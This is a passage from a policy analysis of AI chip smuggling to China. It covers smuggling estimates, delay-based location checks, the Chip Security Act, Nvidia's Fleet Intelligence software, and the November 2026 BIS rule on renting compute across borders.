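The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling comes from Epoch AI, which in April 2026 put the total smuggled to China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). It considers it 90 per cent likely that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two separate estimates, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input.

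The diversion side begins with a list of alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 per cent of this total, so the estimate depends heavily on how one reads them. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, 50,000 missing processors. According to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*, Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the products.

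Epoch AI allows for this by varying the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China from zero to 50,000, and the value of the diverted Supermicro servers from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. It applies a further discount of about 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting. It then divides by an estimated detection rate (the share of all smuggling that has come to light) of about 25 per cent. Dividing the full 282,000 by 0.25 would give 1.1 million. After the discounts, the median is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

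The resale-side estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise, and reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* found between 70 and 100 in 2024. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers that year and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It assumes each dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned. For 2024, multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, so it raises the estimate to include the rest. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

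To combine the two sides, Epoch AI averages the simulated results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain firmer numbers. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the other side's 700,000 than to diversion's 530,000 despite the weighting. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which raises the median when the results are averaged. Averaging also narrows the interval, so the combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than either side's.

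That narrowing probably goes too far, because it assumes that the errors on the two sides are unrelated. Several of the same cases appear on both sides, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the smuggled chips the *Financial Times* reported on sale in China in mid-2025 may be those in the Supermicro indictment. The overlap of the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if the studies were fully independent.

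### The detection rate

The detection rate matters more than any other factor in estimating diversion. Suppose investigators have found smuggling cases in which 200,000 H100e reached China. If they detect 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is 250,000. If they detect 25 per cent, it is 800,000, and at 10 per cent it is 2 million. Investigators cannot work out the detection rate from the detected chips alone.

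Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, but a note gives 10 to 60. Its central value draws on research that found about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI argues that the rate is this high because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable for a large scheme like the one alleged at Supermicro, but less convincing for a trader who sends one server and closes the company.

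Detection also takes time. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held up shipments to the company at the centre of the Supermicro case long before prosecutors made the allegations public. Other investigations from 2025 may still be secret, so the list of known cases is likely to grow.

It is not obvious how a new case should change the estimate. If the detection rate is fixed at 25 per cent, every 10,000 chips discovered add 40,000 to the estimated total, so better policing makes smuggling look worse. But if investigators are finding more chips because they have improved, the detection rate should rise too, and the total might not change.

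### Other estimates

An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) covers only 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of smuggled chips at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send on a portion. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

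ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the CNAS figure for 2024, counting each chip as one H100e, and adds its own simulation for 2025.

| Median estimate, in H100e | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total through 2025 | none | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90 per cent interval for the total | none | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

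Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100-equivalents (H100e). Much of the disagreement is about which chips people smuggle rather than how many. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk 216,000, but Epoch AI assumes that about half were from the Blackwell generation, and one B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

The three are closer to one estimate with two revisions than to three separate measurements, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's result and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. A single event can also change them substantially. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's simulated median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

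A much higher figure appeared in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the power rating of the chip alone. A server with eight H100s draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and dividing by that gives about 1.2 million chips. SemiAnalysis has not explained how it counts power or how it reached its total, so the figure deserves less weight than the others.

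### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia long disputed that many of its chips were being diverted. In May 2025 its co-founder, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. He argued that the company's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip* (2025). By October 2026 the company acknowledged some diversion, but a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the amount found so far was "insignificant", at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases".

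On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says computers with its chips are being smuggled*. He blamed leaks in a long supply chain of other companies.

The half of one per cent may well be accurate, but it is a minimum because it covers only what has reached a courtroom, and courts have proved very little so far. In the Hao Global case, Epoch AI counts just 1,776 chips as reaching China. Nvidia did not say what total its percentage refers to. If it means the roughly 20 million H100e that all chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, half of one per cent is 100,000. At Epoch AI's detection rate of 25 per cent, that would imply 400,000 in all, which is well inside Epoch AI's interval. Whether that amount is negligible depends on the comparison, since Epoch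 AI's median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's.

### Could the neighbour test work for chips?

South-East Asia seems at first to be an ideal place to repeat Bove and Böhmelt's test, because chip imports rose sharply in countries near China after the United States restricted sales to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysian imports of advanced processors rose by more than 3,400 per cent in early 2025. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI figure of 275,000 Nvidia accelerators imported to Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

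Most of that increase could be lawful. An embargoed army has to import a tank to use it, but a company in Shenzhen can use a server in the Malaysian state of Johor remotely. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) said the chips can sit there "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers had remote access to about 1 million H100e abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate for smuggling. Projects in South-East Asia made up the largest part.

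A comparison group cannot remove this confounder. Bove and Böhmelt could subtract the effect of a nearby war because some countries had a war next door and no embargo. American chip restrictions encouraged both smuggling and the building of data centres for Chinese tenants, and both raise imports in the same countries at the same time. The chip restrictions also have only one main target, China, whereas the arms study drew on 753 annual observations of countries beside embargoed states.

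Geography is also less helpful, because servers travel by air and a smuggler does not need a land border. In one Taiwanese case, the suspects allegedly declared Japan as the destination. Some chips also go abroad only for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that Vietnam's testing plants give traders a plausible reason to ship chips there from Taiwan, whether or not they mean to bring the chips back.

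Records of individual shipments are more promising than national totals. In the trade data that C4ADS examined, some valuable shipments had suspiciously round values and no recorded weight or freight cost. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. Such timing, like a jump in a company's share price after a coup, can give investigators a reason to look at the company, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing.

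The Megaspeed subtraction could also work for a whole country. Investigators would take the number of chips a country imported, subtract those it lawfully re-exported and those running in its data centres, and try to trace the rest. Electricity use provides a rough check, as it does for a single hall. If Malaysia's 275,000 accelerators were all H100s, they would need about 340 megawatts before cooling. A shortfall might only mean that new servers were in crates, waiting for a building to open.

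At the December hearing Huang agreed to give senators a full account of Nvidia's revenue and chip shipments in Singapore, Thailand and other South-East Asian markets. That would show how many chips were shipped, but somebody would still have to count the chips in the data centres to work out how many are missing.

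## Locating chips after sale

The International Tracing Instrument, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005, sets common rules for marking small arms and light weapons, though it is not legally binding. Manufacturers should mark each weapon with a serial number, their name and the country of manufacture. Governments should ensure that manufacturing records are kept for at least 30 years and other records, such as import and export records, for at least 20.

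Suppose police recover one of the rifles from a gang abroad. They send its markings to the government of the manufacturing country, which asks the factory who bought the rifle. The factory names a defence ministry, whose register shows that a battalion reported the rifle stolen in 2019. The police now know who last held the rifle lawfully. Often the records end sooner, and Conflict Armament Research identified the last lawful holder in fewer than one in ten of its cases.

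A serial number can identify a missing weapon once someone finds it, but it can't help them find it. The same is true of the serial numbers on servers and AI chips, and the Supermicro indictment shows how easily a smuggler can move a label. But a working chip, unlike a rifle, has a power supply and usually a network connection, so a distant computer can help locate it by sending it a message and timing the reply.

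### Timing the reply

Delay-based location verification uses a "landmark", a trusted server at a known address. A check has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken sets a limit on the distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a technical paper on locating rented chips, gives the formula:

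maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 4 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 800 km. It is not in mainland China, because the nearest part is about 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra, which are within 800 km.

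The chip is nearly always much closer than the limit, because cables bend, routers cause delays and the chip needs time to sign. Avellar warns that smugglers could shorten the reply time with private fibre lines. That could fool a system that compares replies with typical internet delays. A system based on the physical limit is much safer, because even if the whole route were a radio link at the full speed of light, a reply within 8 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,200 km.

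If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the limit rises to 2,500 km, which includes part of southern China, but the chip may still be in Singapore behind a congested network or a slow firewall. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because an operator can add delay but cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove diversion, and a slow reply to a server near China doesn't prove that the chip is somewhere else. A sensible rule would require the owner to produce a fast reply to a landmark near the approved site and count the fastest of many attempts.

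Location checks are harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the chip replied in well under 2 milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the distance limits from several landmarks, which confines the chip to the area where the circles they define overlap.

### Protecting the keys

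A chip's secret key has to stay in a protected part of the chip. If a smuggler could copy the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could keep answering challenges after the chip had left for Shenzhen. Without a copy, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the answer. It could not prepare answers in advance, because every challenge is different.

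Advanced AI chips already contain such keys, which let customers verify the chips' identity. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100 chips, using ordinary servers rented from Google. The landmarks also need protection, since a smuggler who controlled one could record any reply time. Avellar recommends placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site.

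*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested a weaker method, which identifies rented chips by a physical fingerprint when the tenant cannot use their keys. The method located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km and an older V100 to within 298 km. The difference arose mainly because the V100 was farther from the nearest landmark. Either result would be precise enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but not from one in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait.

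### Chips that do not reply

A chip cannot reply to a landmark while it is in a crate or a switched-off server. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, a logistics firm repacked the servers on their way to China, so they might never have come online within reach of a landmark. Their new owners in China would have had no reason to connect them to one.

The useful result is therefore a list of chips that have not replied. To make one, officials need a register of every chip sold and where it should be. A week without a reply may mean nothing, since new servers can wait months for a building to open. But if 2,000 chips still have not replied a year after delivery, an inspector has good reason to visit. With a chip register, officials start from every chip sold and narrow the list to those missing, whereas arms tracing works back from a recovered weapon.

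### Inspectors, cameras and returned chips

Avellar rates several ways of checking that chips are where they should be. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has yet used delay-based checks on a large scale against determined smugglers.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | High | Expensive in staff and travel |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, mostly during installation | Operators may fake the video |
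| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | Operators may stage the tour |
| Returning randomly chosen chips | High | Moderate | Needs a register and trained embassy staff |
| Delay-based check | High | Low | Cannot see chips in transit or switched off |

An inspector can find a particular chip in a particular rack, while a landmark server can only place it within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide. However, the server can check the chip's location every hour, and inspections may be years apart.

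Under a return request, officials would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or similar office. If a company had secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips, a request for 20 would have about an 88 per cent chance of including a missing one. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should be manageable. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. Return requests would also work for chips that are switched off.

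Delay-based checks look cheap. Avellar puts the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer. Even the upper figure is less than the price of 50 servers with eight H100s each. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded that delay-based checks were the cheapest option in the Chip Security Act, according to Infobae. That is plausible, because the cost of inspections rises with every site, while one landmark can check thousands of chips. It makes most sense to combine the two, running delay-based checks all the time and sending inspectors where replies are missing or slow.

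### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips. Its sponsors included Senator Tom Cotton and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version with more flexibility and longer deadlines.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill in June. His text applies to data-centre chips sent to or within foreign countries and leaves Commerce to choose among "chip security mechanisms", which include:

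- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- delay-based checks using a landmark server;
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A Californian cloud company might only have to certify the chips in its Malaysian data centre, while a new local firm might have to run delay-based checks. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the methods it plans to use, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into effect. It could also keep a register of each chip's location and user. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it could waive the requirements for reasons including an undue burden on American competitiveness.

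Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the Act's deadlines are far too long. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after it passes. She also argues that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company might have time to move evidence, and she objects that the register is optional. This is a serious weakness, because without a register officials would struggle to tell which chips had failed to reply.

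The text also became weaker on enforcement between March and June. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce's rule to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include this requirement.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and cost the government $12 million through 2031. It also puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but that figure covers little more than supplying information. It leaves out most of what chip makers and their customers might spend on compliance, because conditions on an export licence do not legally count as a mandate.

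The Act is close to becoming law, in the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final negotiations, but as of early December 2026 negotiators had not released the text and Congress had not passed the package. If the one-year deadline survives and the president signs the package in December 2026, the first requirements would be due by December 2027.

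### Is the technology ready?

The chip industry has fought the bill since 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, but he also sponsors the bill and so has an interest in tracking being seen as feasible.

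Other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". In *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, a Reuters report carried by the Bangkok Post, two people who know Google's operations say it already tracks the location of chips in its own data centres.

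"Untested" is a fairer criticism of chip tracking than "infeasible". Google has no reason to evade its own tracking, and a successful demonstration on a few H100s is weak evidence of how well a system would withstand a smuggler with a large budget. The Action Fund replies that the industry's demand for validation on a global scale is circular, since nobody can validate a system globally without deploying it. Commerce could avoid this circularity by starting with a few large data centres in countries where it already requires licences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that smugglers can fool software more easily than a hardware mechanism, but argues that a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

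### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While its trade association was opposing the bill, Nvidia was developing software that can estimate where chips are, which is part of what the bill would require. It announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a tool for data-centre operators who want to know which chips are overheating, idle or failing. The operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends measurements to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can inspect it.

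Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that a smuggler could decline to install the software. But in November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring South-East Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted official partner status, which brings better access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

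On 30 November, three days before its chief executive faced the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI compute, to use the software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites. Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained how it will verify locations during audits. For comparison, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors.

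The announcement makes it hard to keep calling location checks infeasible, but the software will detect few diverted chips unless someone compares the chips it reports with the chips Nvidia sold. A cloud company could install it on the 3,000 chips in its data center and leave out the 1,000 it has sold to a dealer. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result. Under the Act, Commerce could set the standard itself and demand the data, but it could also accept Nvidia's system.

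### Privacy and security objections

Opponents also worry that a tracking system could expose more than a chip's location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the American government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have held keys that let it listen to calls. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the design, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

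The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Clipper was meant to give the government access to the content of calls, whereas a delay-based check needs only the chip's identity and reply time, and does not reveal what the chip is processing. But any new code that accepts outside messages gives attackers something to probe. A register of every advanced chip's location would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

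Buyers may distrust the system even if it is secure. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that the chips had a kill switch or a backdoor. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of the state. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives said the rules would discourage export deals.

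This objection is strongest for customers who have a good alternative. For now, a Malaysian data centre that wants the fastest chips has few other suppliers, and its owner may prefer an automatic check to repeated visits by American officials. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would also consider looser export rules for countries whose chips have security mechanisms, which would give honest buyers something in return.

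### Locating a chip and disabling it

Knowing that a chip is in Shenzhen does not stop anyone there from using it. Fleet Intelligence cannot switch chips off, and Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks, a kill switch, or a block on use outside an approved area. After a diversion, officials would still have to rely on prosecutions, trade restrictions and pressure on the supplier.

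Foster wants to go further. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. He now says that in 2027 he will propose operating licences that each advanced chip would have to verify before it could connect.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how such a chip might work. Designers would add thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some circuitry that the chip needs. A block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature using a key fixed in its permanent memory and then grants an allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the chip until a new licence arrives. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about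 half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

A chip that needs a renewable allowance to run would not need to reveal its location. A diverted server might avoid every landmark, but it would stop working once its allowance ran out and the authority refused to renew it. This is the main advantage over delay-based checks, which do not work on a chip that its owner keeps offline.

Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Chips already sold would be unaffected, though they will make up a shrinking share of the world's compute.

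Nuclear weapons have had a comparable lock since the 1960s. The United States fitted warheads that it kept on its allies' territory with permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. But those warheads remained American property, whereas a company that buys chips expects to control them. Under Foster's plan, the company's data centre could run only as long as the licensing authority kept renewing its licences. A mistake by that authority, or the theft of its signing key, could affect lawful customers around the world.

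## Renting computing power across borders

A company barred from buying AI chips can try to rent them instead. Suppose a firm in Shenzhen wants to use 1,000 H100s, and a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent has that many in a data center in Johor. The Shenzhen firm opens an account, sends its program and training data over the internet, and downloads the finished weights after the servers in Johor have trained the model. The chips stay in Johor, so an inspector who visited the data center would find all of them there.

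Until November 2026 this arrangement seemed to be lawful, as long as the Malaysian company had bought the chips lawfully.

### Why the rules on shipments did not apply

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control goods, software and technology, and a customer who only uses a computer remotely receives none of these from its owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

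The October 2023 chip rule came closer to covering rentals. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But the rule did not mention renting, and it was unclear whether a chip owned by a Malaysian company could be "for" the Chinese customer renting it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies then built data centres in South-East Asia to sell computing time to China. Renting out chips in this way seemed to carry no legal risk, although smuggling them could lead to prison.

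In May 2025 BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a tenant would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial tenants. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese customers could use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, which shows how much business this gap allowed.

### The nearest counterpart in arms law

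A rifle's owner has to hand it over before a renter can fire it, and American arms rules treat even a temporary loan as a transfer. But a government can help a foreign army without sending it weapons, for instance by training its pilots, and American law has long covered this kind of help as a "defense service".

Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), defense services include helping foreigners design, make, repair or use a weapon, and training foreign forces. An American needs the State Department's approval to provide these services, usually for a written technical assistance agreement. The requirement applies even if all the information involved is public.

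The government has enforced this against people who shipped nothing. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral, whose engineers then helped review the accident. The government accused Loral of giving China unlicensed help with its rockets, and the company settled for $14 million in 2002. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges that included running hacking operations for a company in the United Arab Emirates without a licence.

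These cases show that export law can cover a service, but they are a poor match for renting out a data centre, because a defense service consists mostly of skill. Loral's engineers had knowledge of rocket failures that was useful to their Chinese counterparts, while the Shenzhen firm has its own engineers and needs only the machines. Defense services must also concern items on the Munitions List, which does not include commercial AI chips. The rules apply to Americans, so they would not cover a Malaysian company that rents out computing power.

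Renting computing power resembles, in one way, hiring a private military company that brings its own helicopters, because the client gets the use of equipment it does not own. But the company's crew flies the helicopters and can see the target. In a rented data centre, the customer runs the machines, and the owner may not know what the customer is using them for.

### The data-centre control

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 19 November 2026 tries to regulate this service by controlling the chips. According to BIS, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026)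 counts 22 restricted countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With H100s, it takes 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough. The 758 H100s and their servers draw a little under one megawatt before cooling, whereas BIS, in its May 2025 guidance, had directed exporters' attention to data centres above ten megawatts.

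WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But a tenant can do a lot with 757 H100s. Training DeepSeek's V3, one of the best Chinese models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A tenant just under the limit could repeat that training in about five months. Leading models now need far more computing than V3 did, so the threshold restricts the largest projects but still allows useful smaller ones.

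An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading its Chinese tenants over several buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as a single pool. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators might still avoid the limit, since no single operator or linked group would exceed it. The company would have trouble using all 3,500 chips for one training run, because they could not exchange results quickly enough, but it could easily use them to answer customers' questions.

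The licence requirement still applies after the sale. If the Malaysian company first rents its chips to a local bank and later to the firm in Shenzhen, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, although the chips have not moved. The company then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. American-owned data centres abroad need one too, despite their exemption from the separate licence requirement for five countries.

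Two of the rule's features resemble arms regulation. First, an exporter that ships without a licence must give the recipient written notice of the data-centre restriction, much as the invoice for a weapons export forbids resale without approval. Second, the rule covers some chips built into foreign-made products. Foreign goods with a small enough share of American content normally fall outside the EAR, but Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that this relief does not apply if someone knows the product is going to a prohibited data centre. The ITAR have a similar "see-through" rule, under which an American weapons part stays under American control inside a foreign aircraft.

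### Knowing the customer's customers

A chip supplier breaks the new rule only if it has "knowledge" of what the data centre is doing, which under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. To stop suppliers from protecting themselves by never asking, BIS expects them to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

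The presumption is weaker against a data centre that hands over false records, like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

The checks must also go beyond the names on the contracts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS reads "for an entity" in the new control to cover a data centre that rents to a company from an unrestricted country, if that company is training models for a Chinese firm or supplying models to one. A start-up in Singapore that rents chips in Johor and sells its model to a bank in Shanghai could therefore bring the data centre under the rule. Data centres rarely ask customers who will buy their products, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to find out.

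BIS also reinterpreted the same phrase in the old rule. It now argues that the 2023 control has always covered chips sent to a data centre where a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It advises companies that broke the control under this reading to report themselves.

The old and new controls can therefore give different results. If a Chinese tenant uses 600 of a hall's 1,000 H100s, it is below the new threshold, but the chips may have needed a licence under the 2023 rule because the tenant uses more than half of them. If the tenant uses 1,000 of 10,000, only the new control applies.

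Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair, because the opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave good reason to think that renting was outside the rules. More recent advice was hardly clearer. Under guidance discussed in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using advanced chips if their activities were "consistent with the EAR", but it was unclear whether those activities were.

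### Shopping recommendations and the 90-day deadline

The licence requirement does not apply if the data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which products to show an online shopper. BIS judges that these systems do not pose the same threat. The system may only rank, filter or suggest things, and it may not contain a model that generates text, images or other new content. The supplier must report its checks, the Chinese company's name and the amount of computing power.

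The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on the software that a tenant runs, and a tenant can switch overnight from recommending products to training a language model on the same chips.

Data centres already providing significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS does not explicitly make the service itself illegal, perhaps because an operator that keeps the same tenant has not changed how it uses the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Legal 500 adds that the rule gives no factors for reviewing applications and leaves unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting at the deadline.

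### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). It had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November, and it will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the session ends in early January 2027.

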